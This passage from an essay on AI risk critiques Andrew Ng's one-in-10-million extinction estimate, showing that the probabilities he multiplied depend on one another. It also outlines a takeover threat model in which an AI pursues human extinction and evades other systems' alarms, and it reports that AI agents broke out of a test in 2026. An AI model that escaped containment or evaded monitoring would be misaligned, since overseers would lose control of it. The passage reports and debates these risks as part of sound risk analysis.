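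Ng's case also rests on his view that the danger is small. He got his figure of one in 10 million by multiplying three estimates: one in 1,000 that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, one in 100 that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and one in 100 that it gains the means to succeed. He meant this to illustrate a method, but the method is weak because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. A system capable enough to evade the others would probably also be better at acquiring the means. If each of the last two chances were 50%, the result would be one in 4,000.

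Despite the comparison with Mars, Ng supports some early work. In the same statement, he asks Congress to give government agencies more money to develop realistic scenarios for AI risks, including catastrophic ones, and to estimate their probability. Bergal argues that a long wait would make basic safety research and institutional reform more useful than projects that assume today's methods.

Researchers can now study real systems, such as the AI agents that broke out of a test in 2026, and Ng himself wants better containment and monitoring for those agents. The objection that nobody knows the design of future systems is now much weaker for dangers that those systems will share with these agents, though it still applies to dangers specific to methods not yet invented.
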